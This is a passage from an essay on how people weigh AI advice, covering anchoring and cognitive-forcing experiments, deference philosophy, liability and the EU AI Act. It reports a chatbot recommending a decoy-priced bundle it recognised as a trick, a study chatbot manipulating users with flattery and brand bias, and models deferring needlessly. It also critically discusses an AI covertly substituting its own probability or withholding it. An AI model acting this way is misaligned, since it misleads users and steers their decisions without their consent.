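BIT randomly assigned participants to four groups. One had no AI. Another could click to chat with an assistant based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. The third received the assistant's advice by default, although the same document says elsewhere that these participants had to send it at least one message before answering. In the fourth, the assistant asked questions that encouraged reflection and had instructions not to give answers.

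Giving people the AI's advice by default almost removed the effect of the anchor. The gap between the medians fell from 24,000 to 2,000 by one of BIT's figures and to about 800 by another. Both medians were close to the true number of births, which suggests that many people adopted the AI's answer. Adopting it was the right choice in this case. The gap was still about 9,600 in the group that could click for help.

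The reflective assistant left a gap of about 19,600, which wasn't significantly smaller than the gap with no AI. Good questions can't supply a fact that people don't have, whether an assistant or an analyst asks them.

Other questions show both the benefit and the danger of following an AI. In one, participants imagined being a taxi driver whose app showed that 11% of drivers arrived late by one route and 15% by another. Some then read that they had taken the better route but arrived late, and that their passenger had missed a flight. This made people 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time if they had no AI, but only 10 points more likely if they were given AI advice by default.

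But the AI made people more susceptible to a sales trick. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive bundle of print and online access. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription at the same price as the bundle. That extra option is clearly worse than the bundle, so it shouldn't make the cheap subscription less attractive. Yet it cut the share of people choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 points without AI and by about 30 points when people received AI advice by default. BIT examined the assistant's answers and found that the assistant could identify the trick and still recommend the bundle as the most logical choice.

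The comparisons between groups are less reliable than they appear, because many people dropped out. In the group with no AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who got advice by default and 65% of those with the reflective assistant. BIT calculates that some of the differences could shrink substantially or even reverse under the worst assumptions about the people who left. The anchoring effect among people without AI is more reliable, since nearly all of them finished. The trial also did not test whether answering first helps, because no group had to answer before getting the AI's help.

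### Making people think first

Asking for the user's estimate before showing the AI's is an example of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that interrupts quick judgments and makes people think before they decide. The idea comes from medicine, where the steps include checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. In the three cognitive forcing conditions, others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait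 30 seconds for it.

| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed its mistake in 64% of choices if its advice appeared immediately, but in only 48% with forcing. People still did much better on those meals with no AI, and forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

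Forcing hardly changed accuracy across all the meals, but it helped on the ones the AI got wrong. This implies that people did slightly worse on the meals the AI got right, at roughly 67% with forcing compared with 72% without it. Forcing seems to have made people follow the AI less overall, which would help them if the advisor were poor and hurt them if it were excellent. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so an owner might benefit as much from waiting 30 seconds for the AI's number as from giving their own first.

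Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had already seen signs of this difference. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking get the whole replacement right more often, but the improvement among other people was so small that it could have been due to chance.

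The way the AI words its advice may matter more in such cases. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. Giving a probability of 0.25 without adding "so don't open" is closer to flagging than to recommending, though the experiment didn't test probabilities.

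Forcing can also mean making people do some of the reasoning themselves. In two experiments with 264 and 210 people, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that giving only part of an explanation reduced over-reliance on an AI's suggestions. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. People can check suggestions themselves in both tasks, which an owner can't do with a probability of 0.25.

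Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer work by having 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who did neither exercise. After adjustment for the tasks and for differences between participants, the odds of a correct assessment were about half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for those who did neither exercise. Because the simple and adjusted comparisons point in opposite directions, the experiment gives little reason to recommend looking for assumptions.

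In their own experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Without any warning, people followed its manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings from a separate program as the manipulation happened cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either of the others. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm from requiring a response.

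Chappidi and colleagues note other research showing that forcing can even make people more inclined to defer to a machine. So requiring extra effort from users won't necessarily make them more careful. Asking for a probability first still has a practical advantage over most of these methods, because it leaves a record of what the user thought before seeing the AI's number.

### The order of the evidence

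The owner's judgment may also depend on whether the AI's number comes before or after other information about the café. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Amazon's AI-written summaries of customer reviews. In the study, 278 people rated four products on five-point scales. They rated each product from its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or some customer reviews, and once more after seeing the other. The researchers prepared positive and negative versions of each summary, so a summary could contradict the reviews.

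The AI summary moved people's opinions of a product about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews, but only 0.4 points when it came after. Reviews had about the same influence in either position. This may be partly sensible, since a summary adds less for someone who has just read the reviews. But participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summaries had moved them more, so they may not have noticed how much the summaries influenced them.

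The experiment shows that a first judgment doesn't protect people from a strong later influence, but it doesn't compare judging first with judging second, because everyone gave a rating before seeing the summary. An owner who gives a hasty 0.6 and then sees 0.25 might be influenced as much as someone who never gave a number. Going through the lease, the accounts and the staffing before the AI's estimate appears would probably help more, and the conditioning phase of an analyst's interview does this.

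### When people ignore good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. Researchers call this "algorithm aversion" when the advice comes from a machine. Ibrahim and colleagues list overconfidence in one's own ability and distrust after seeing a machine make mistakes among its causes. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* found a preference for decision support from people over support from AI in the treatment of depression.

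In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, the same people made both kinds of mistake. The 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 predictions of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They answered, saw an AI's advice with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. On their own, participants were right 64% of the time on average, while each AI was right in 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%.

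In the income task with one AI, people who were wrong at first ignored the AI's correct answer 41% of the time, and people who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer 51% of the time. In the reoffending task, people changed their answers much less often. They ignored correct advice 64% of the time and followed wrong advice 27% of the time. In the dating task, the median participant with one AI ended up with 64% correct, but copying the AI every time would have given 70%.

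Some participants saw advice from three or five AIs instead of one. Three AIs improved accuracy from about 71% to 74% in the income task and from 64% to 68% in the dating task, while five gave no further benefit. In the reoffending task, five AIs raised the rate of agreement from 80% to 85%, but neither measure of reliance changed significantly. The majority view of five AIs may simply have matched people's existing views more often.

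Unanimity had a much larger effect. When three AIs all gave the correct answer in the income task, 90% of the people who had been wrong switched to it, compared with 46% when one AI disagreed. But when all three were wrong, people who had been right kept their answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one AI disagreed. A unanimous panel deserves more weight because it is more likely to be right, but these people gave it nearly as much weight when it was wrong. An advisor that told the café owner "I made this forecast three times and got about 0.25 each time" could have a similar effect, even though the repeated forecasts would mostly rely on the same evidence.

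Asking users for their probability first may make them more likely to ignore good advice. The owner's 0.6 can become an anchor just as the AI's 0.25 can, and an owner who has stated it may feel obliged to defend it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more likely to trust and accept an AI's recommendations on how urgently patients needed care when these matched their own judgments. It is partly reasonable to prefer agreement, because two matching opinions are more likely to be right than one. But advice is most useful when it corrects a mistake, and users who accept only advice that matches their own judgment lose that benefit.

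### From choices to probabilities

None of the main experiments in this area asked people for the probability of an uncertain event:

| Experiment | What people gave | Did they answer before seeing AI output? |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Choices of ingredients | In one of the forcing designs |
| BIT | Mostly choices, with one estimate of a known quantity | Not required |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Yes-or-no predictions, with confidence ratings | Yes |
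| Wang and colleagues | Ratings of products | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Reviews of AI drafts | No |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Choices during a conversation | No |

A yes-or-no answer hides most changes in belief. An owner who moves from 0.6 to 0.46 still says "open", so a researcher who recorded only decisions would conclude that the AI had no effect. An owner who moves from 0.34 to 0.32 switches from "open" to "stay put" and seems to have adopted the AI's advice, even though their belief has barely changed. Researchers therefore can't treat rates of switching as weights of advice.

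Someone who disagrees with an AI about a probability can also settle anywhere between the two numbers, while someone who disagrees about which ingredient to remove has to pick one. People might therefore defer completely less often with probabilities than they do in these experiments. The radiologists, who did give probabilities, moved too little toward the AI's answer, but they were trained professionals reading the kind of image they read every day. A café owner with no experience of second branches might behave more like the people guessing the number of births, who seem to have adopted the AI's answer almost unchanged.

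An experiment could measure how much the order matters. Suppose 200 owners are randomly split into two equal groups. The first group gives probabilities averaging 0.6, then sees an AI's estimate of 0.25 and revises to an average of 0.5. The second group sees the AI's 0.25 before answering and averages 0.39. Because the split was random, the second group would probably also have averaged about 0.6 without the AI. The AI's number therefore had an average weight of about 0.6 for the people who saw it first and 0.29 for those who answered first.

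That would measure the influence of the AI's number, but not whether the owners were better off. To find that out, the researchers would need to wait for the outcomes and compare the two groups' Brier scores. If the AI was much more accurate than the owners, the group that saw its number first might well score better because it deferred more. The result could also change as AI forecasts improve, because an owner who sticks to 0.6 gives up more accuracy when the AI is better. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues could reasonably treat a 25% error rate as typical and worry mainly about over-reliance.

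### The cost of asking first

Extra steps take time and patience. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Participants also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. The people who liked and trusted the AI most did worst when it was wrong, so satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to whether a design helps.

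The people in that experiment were paid to finish, but users of a free chatbot can leave. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a warning that people typically abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, no matter how much the effort improves their decisions. Professionals making high-stakes decisions may tolerate more effort.

BIT's trial suggests that much of the extra time and drop-out comes from using an AI at all. The median participant took about six minutes without AI, just over seven with AI on request, and almost ten with either advice by default or the reflective assistant, so being asked questions took practically no longer than being given answers. Slightly more people dropped out with the reflective assistant than with advice by default, but waiting for the AI's replies probably accounts for much of the drop-out in both.

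None of these experiments measured how much effort it takes to answer one question about probability, which should be far less than a full interview takes. If even that is too much, the advisor can ask whether the owner thinks the café's chance of success is above or below one in three. An answer given before the owner sees the 0.25 is enough to show whether the AI's number changed the decision, but not to calculate a weight of advice, because "above one in three" could mean 0.35 or 0.9.

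## Whose beliefs the decision should rest on

Suppose the owner gives a probability of 0.6, sees the AI's 0.25 and still prefers 0.6. Many people would say that the decision should then rest on 0.6, because it is the owner's decision. The decision analysts' rule that an analysis should rest on the decision maker's beliefs seems to imply the same. Someone who appeals to the owner's autonomy could mean any of three things, which have different consequences for an AI advisor.

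### Three claims about autonomy

Almost everyone accepts that the user has a right to decide, so the owner chooses whether to sign the lease. This rules out an AI that signs or turns down the lease without permission, but little else. An owner who is told only "don't open" is still free to open, whatever probability the AI used.

A more demanding view is that users have a right to base their decisions on beliefs they hold and understand. An AI violates that right if it replaces the user's probability with its own without telling them. An owner who enters 0.6 and gets back an expected value of −25,000 will think the figure follows from their own belief, when it follows from the AI's 0.25. They can still open the café, but they have a false idea of what their own judgment implies. An AI that shows its 0.25 openly avoids misleading them. If the owner thinks it over and adopts 0.25 as their own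 belief, an analysis based on it respects them as much as one based on 0.6.

A reasonable standard for understanding the 0.25 seems to be that the owner knows what event it refers to, whose estimate it is, and what it assumes about the rent and the manager. If people had to be able to reconstruct the reasons for everything they believed, nobody could take a doctor's word about side effects. An owner who is told only "don't open" doesn't have enough information to meet even the weaker standard.

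Some people also think that forming one's own beliefs is valuable in itself, even if somebody else would form better ones. That is a reason for the AI to ask questions and let the owner think before it shows any estimate, however clearly labelled. But other things can matter more. Someone who enjoys doing their own tax return may still hire an accountant when a mistake would cost 25,000, and the owner can likewise choose to rely on the AI's estimate for the café.

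### Withholding a number for the user's own good

An AI designed to promote independent thinking might refuse to reveal its 0.25 even when the owner asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will be good for them. Courts keep hearsay and details of a defendant's past crimes from juries because such evidence might make a false verdict more likely. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman called this epistemic paternalism and argued that it was sometimes legitimate, depending on matters such as who controls the evidence and how far that control extends.

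Refusing to give the 0.25 in case the owner anchors on it fits this description, and so does hidden substitution if the AI conceals it hoping to steer the owner to a better choice. Both are harder to justify than the courtroom rule. The defendant bears the consequences of a jury's mistake and so has good reason to want misleading evidence kept out, but an owner who makes a mistake is mostly the one who suffers for it. A judge also rules on one trial at a time, whereas a company that sets a chatbot's default behaviour controls what millions of people see.

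Delaying the number is much easier to defend. The AI can say that it has an estimate, ask for the owner's first, and show its own immediately if the owner objects. If the owner agrees to wait, the delay isn't paternalistic.

### How far to trust an advisor

None of this tells the owner what to do with the 0.25 after seeing it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, begins with the simplest case, complete deference. Someone treats a weather forecaster as an expert if, for any weather event H and any probability x,

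P(H | the forecaster's probability for H is x) = x.

This means deferring both to the forecaster's information and to the way she reasons from it. It would be a mistake if she were drunk, or if the listener knew something important that she didn't. Elga imagines a man who has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain, while the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. The man shouldn't copy her 5%, but he shouldn't ignore it either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru:

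P(H | the forecaster has probabilities P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is the extra information that the listener has.

The landlord's private offer of a cheap rent plays the same role for the owner. An owner who treats the AI as a guru adopts the probability it would give if it knew about the offer, 1/3 in the earlier example. The owner might have to guess what a human forecaster would say, but can easily tell an AI about the offer and ask again. This method doesn't work for anything the owner knows but can't put into words.

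Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. Nobody should believe a forecaster who predicts that it will rain eggplants, and nobody can be certain of having picked a good advisor. For ordinary cases he proposes that, when you and an advisor disagree, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you thought you were to be right in such a disagreement before you worked through the question. The earlier calculation favoured the owner staying put only if the AI's number had more than about a 76% chance of being the right one. On Elga's view, the owner should judge that chance by how good the AI is at questions like this, not by whether 0.25 seems too low.

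He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and start out thinking they are equally good at it. If one could reasonably be 70% sure she was right each time they disagreed, after enough disagreements she could be almost certain that she was the better judge, without ever learning the result of a race. An owner who rejected an AI's forecasts year after year, and counted every rejection as a mistake by the AI, would be making the same error.

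### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a much stronger kind of deference. In the passages quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, she holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. She compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who is late for work but accepts the law's authority stops without weighing the lateness against the law.

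The main argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Lackey (2018) sets it out in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before attacking it. Suppose an authority is right more often than I am, and I lean towards its verdict without always following it. My error rate falls to the authority's where I follow it but stays as high as before where I overrule it. So I can match the authority only by following it every time.

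Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People tend to predict green 75% of the time, which makes them right in

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of cases. Rats predict green every time and are right in 75%.

Raz explicitly assumes that no other relevant information is available. A café owner who knows about the landlord's offer has such information, and could do better than the AI by overruling it in the right cases.

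Lackey similarly argues that a person who follows an authority except when they know it is wrong would do better than someone who always follows it. But to do this, they have to keep considering their own reasons. Zagzebski allows that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may decide that the doctor isn't an authority after all. Lackey asks how the advice could seem outrageous to a patient who has set aside everything else they know about pills. She also worries that people who lose faith in an authority after years of relying on it will have little evidence of their own, because they had no reason to collect any.

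Lackey would treat every expert as an advisor, like an expert witness whose testimony the jury weighs alongside the other evidence. Such an expert has to be able to answer questions. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, knowing only that a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist can't explain or defend it. An owner who gets a probability of 0.25 without reasons will likewise be unable to explain or defend it when the bank asks why the plan has changed.

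This is a good reply to Zagzebski, but it assumes that people can weigh an expert's opinion sensibly. The radiologists in the earlier experiment weighed an AI's probabilities along with their own judgment and were no more accurate on average. If most people combine the numbers that badly, adopting the better source's number may work better in practice, even though careful weighing would be better still. Lackey's earlier *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* is compatible with this, since it holds that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace our own with them.

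### Whether an AI can be an authority

Zagzebski and Lackey wrote about people. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has since considered whether artificial systems could be epistemic authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some AI systems may qualify, provided authority depends on being reliable and well placed to know and doesn't require having beliefs or intending to communicate.

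Lange nevertheless rejects the idea that an AI's output should replace the user's reasons. He worries that people will assume an accurate but opaque system has already accounted for what they know. An owner who thought this might not mention the cheap rent. He also argues that AI systems lack the signs people use to recognise a failing expert, such as hesitation or visible errors of reasoning. That is less true of current chatbots, which can give reasons and express doubt, although those reasons may not fully reflect what produced the number.

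On Lange's own account, users should hold back from deferring in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the AI probably hasn't considered.

If none of these conditions applies, the user should defer. At least two apply to the café, because forecasting contests have tested AI on elections and share prices, not second cafés, and the owner knows about the rent. So the owner doesn't have to accept the 0.25. But Lange's rule is closer to Zagzebski's than it first appears, because the user's own reasons stop mattering when no condition applies. If AI systems built up a good record on small businesses, and owners told them everything relevant, the owner would have few grounds for keeping 0.6. Lange thinks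 few current systems would easily meet his standard.

Some philosophers deny that AI could be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that no AI system can have genuine expertise, and that people have no obligation to rely on one, even if it is highly accurate. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they say. Even if both arguments succeed, the 0.25 could still be good evidence, just as a barometer reading is good evidence about the weather although a barometer has no expertise and takes no responsibility.

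### Choosing to defer

Zagzebski's view also suggests that respect for autonomy can support using the AI's probability. She argues that another person's belief has authority for me because I conscientiously judge that I will do better by adopting it than by working the question out myself. An owner who looks into the AI's record, concludes that it forecasts better and decides to use 0.25 has exercised judgment about whom to trust, as people do when they choose an accountant. Making this owner stick with 0.6 would respect their autonomy less than letting them use 0.25.

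The argument justifies deference only when the owner has chosen to defer. It doesn't entitle the AI to use its own number by default, just as being a good accountant doesn't entitle anyone to take over a stranger's books.

The owner's choice is also only as good as the information behind it. Lackey points out that someone raised in an extremist group can conscientiously judge that the group's teachings are the best guide to the truth, because those teachings have shaped their judgment. An owner who knows only what the AI has told them about its forecasting has a milder form of this problem. They need a record of the AI's forecasts from another source, preferably on similar questions.

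They also need to be able to change their mind. Lange warns that experts who always defer to an AI may lose the skill to check it. This is a bigger danger for a loan officer who assesses cafés every week than for an owner who does it twice in a lifetime.

### Facts from the AI, values from the user

One compromise is for the AI to supply the probability and the owner to say what each outcome is worth. The AI may well be the better forecaster, but only the owner knows how much losing the house would hurt. Philosophers have long debated whether scientists who give advice can separate facts from values in this way.

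Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists can't avoid value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An AI that puts the chance of failure at 75% and tells the owner "the café will fail" makes the same kind of judgment, because whether 75% is high enough to state flatly depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

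Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet inoculating a monkey, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits both, but they can both use the same probability. In the same way, 0.25 is useful both to the owner with a threshold of 1/3, who should stay put, and to the owner who has wanted a second café for twenty years and has a threshold of 0.2. "The café will fail" would mislead the second owner. An AI that talks to millions of people with different stakes has even more reason than a scientist to give the probability.

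Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so has still made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that kind of hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion, arguing that science advisors have to make such judgments for practical reasons.

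An AI advisor that supplies a probability must choose how to round it and what to forecast. Suppose its calculations give 0.34, and the owner will open the café if it says "about 35%" but not if it says "about 30%". Rounding down to be cautious means judging that a failed café is worse than a missed opportunity. Little is at stake in this case, because opening at 0.34 is worth only 2,000 on average. The choice of what to forecast can matter much more. Whether success means staying open or earning back the investment depends on what the owner cares about.

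So the compromise works only approximately. The owner has to help define the question as well as value the answers, and has facts the AI needs. But an AI that reports a probability, with a range and its main assumptions, leaves far fewer value judgments hidden than one that states what will happen.

### What "don't open" hides

A recommendation combines a probability with a judgment about which mistakes are worse. When Yamin and colleagues inferred that judgment from AI models' diagnoses, it took the form of a loss function, which assigns a cost to each kind of mistake. If p is the model's stated probability that a patient is ill, the expected costs of its three options are

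- diagnosing the illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed illness
- deferring the decision: cost of deferral.

The researchers assumed that a model usually picks the option with the lowest expected cost. Their method shows only how large the costs are relative to each other.

The owner could do something similar by asking about several possible sites. Suppose the AI recommends opening where it puts the chance of success at 0.7 or 0.6, but not where it puts it at 0.5 or 0.25. Its threshold must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. With 200,000 to gain and 100,000 to lose, it therefore weights losses two to three times as heavily as gains. The owner weights them equally, which gives a threshold of 1/3. At a site with a 0.45 chance of success, the AI would advise against opening even though the owner should open by their own values.

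A single "don't open" reveals much less. An AI with a probability of 0.25 would give that advice if it counted a unit lost as more than two-thirds of a unit gained, so it might share the owner's attitude to money or be ten times as cautious.

Advice to "talk to an accountant first" isn't neutral either, because an owner whose landlord wants an answer by Friday could lose the site by waiting. In some of the tests, the models deferred almost every time, as if deferring had almost no downside.

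Telling the AI about the owner's values may not be enough to fix this. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, their decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but the implied cost ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 on high reasoning and in 25% on its lowest reasoning level. Giving the models the true probability of illness also changed their apparent values. They began to act as if deferring was worse, compared with a wrong diagnosis, than before. Newer models may be better at keeping probabilities and values separate, but an advisor can avoid the problem by calculating the expected values from the owner's stated gains and losses and showing its working.

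### Refusing a forecast

Alexander gives an unusually frank account of rejecting AI forecasts. He asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. The movement he belongs to had recently put its money and energy into getting such a treaty.

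Alexander didn't give up hope. He argued that AI forecasters have a good record on questions such as who will win the next election, but that there is less evidence about how well they predict long-term, society-wide or very strange events. He also said that AI experts had sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. But he admitted that it was "a bad look" to predict that other people would stubbornly distrust AI forecasts and then reject the first one that really challenged his own worldview.

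His reasons fit two of Lange's conditions, an untested area and a rival source with a good record. The forecasters who gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 lend him some support. Elga also lends some support by arguing that people can reasonably give less weight to an advisor they think has been wrong about closely related questions. Elga's example is two friends who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Someone who thinks forecasters have misjudged AI for years could likewise trust them less about an AI treaty.

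But Alexander had also asked FutureSearch whether respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and he didn't raise the same objection to its answer of 7%, though that too would be a long-term, society-wide change. Experts who foresaw how fast AI would improve don't necessarily know what two governments will sign. If the question is too strange for AI forecasters, we should be less sure of the 1%, but that doesn't support any particular higher number. *Preemptive Authority* argues that the outrageousness of an expert's judgment isn't by itself a good reason to reject it, and a forecast's being unwelcome is an even weaker reason.

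Alexander may not have needed to reject the forecasts. By the threshold formula, a gamble with a 1% chance of success is worth taking if success would gain more than 99 times what failure would lose, or about 44 times if the chance is 2.2%. Someone who thinks a treaty could prevent a catastrophe might easily believe the gain is that large, although a full calculation would need to estimate how much the campaign raises the chance of a treaty. Jeffrey makes a similar point about Socrates, who thought people should pursue knowledge even if they might never attain it. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort, the search is worthwhile even if the chance of success is about one in a thousand.

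Likewise, the owner who has wanted a second café for twenty years can defend the plan without defending a probability of 0.6. This is easier to see when an advisor asks about values and probabilities separately.

Other owners will need a reason to keep their own number. Before showing its estimate, the AI can test that reason by asking what would make the owner distrust the estimate. An owner who answers "you don't know my street" has a reason that would apply equally to an estimate of 0.8. If the owner raises the objection only after seeing 0.25, it may have more to do with wanting the café.

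## Who answers for the number, and how errors are found

Suppose the owner opens the café based on an estimate of 0.6, it closes in its second year, and the bank asks where the 0.6 came from. If the estimate was the owner's own, the owner can describe what they knew about the site, the lease and the manager, and say which they misjudged. If it came from an expert the owner named, the owner answers for choosing that expert and accepting the number, and the expert answers for how they reached it. Ed Smallcastle had a reason to take care with his sales forecast, because he would have had to explain it to a boss who relied on it almost completely.

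An AI can't lose its job or reputation as Smallcastle could, so people have to answer for its number. The owner answers for relying on it. The company that built the AI answers for how the system makes forecasts and for what it tells users about their quality. One failed café is little evidence of how well the company did either. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law, and according to Agent Liability EU's *Future Proof The Authority Stack*, AI software will then count as a product. An owner who sued under such a law would still need to show that the software was defective, and a single probability is poor evidence of that. If somebody keeps a record of many forecasts, the company can more reasonably answer for that record.

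### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. This protects the technology's reputation instead of the operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports attributed the accident mainly to human error.

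The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when lowering it would have saved the plane. American news outlets focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

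Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and both the press coverage and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and that investigators had already found the fault by the time the public heard about it.

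An owner who sees the AI's 0.25, reads its reasons and opens anyway isn't in a moral crumple zone, because the owner had real control over the choice. Hidden substitution comes closer, because the owner may have to defend a conclusion to a business partner without knowing that it rests on the AI's number. Employees are even more exposed. A loan officer with two minutes per application and a screen that shows "decline" is officially the decision maker, but can do little more than accept the result. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common moral crumple zones are. She also writes about public blame, not legal liability.

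### What the law expects of the person in charge

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for a human decision. The article doesn't require overseers to form their own view before they see the system's output.

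These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. A chatbot that discusses opening a second café with the owner probably isn't a high-risk system, but one that a bank uses to judge the owner's creditworthiness could be.

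Someone with the power to override an AI may still be afraid to use it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to imagine a lawsuit over a cancer patient whom chemotherapy had harmed. A hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated the doctor's decision from 1 to 7, where higher means more reasonable. The averages for 1,202 American adults were:

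| | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's advice raised a doctor's reasonableness rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.29. Doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose were therefore rated lowest, because they had gone against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice were rated about equally reasonable.

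The study also included 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts where American courts use juries. These doctors, too, judged the nonstandard dose more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. The 1,358 German adults who weren't doctors did not, but they gave some credit for the AI's agreement when the doctor chose the standard dose. The researchers collected these answers in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

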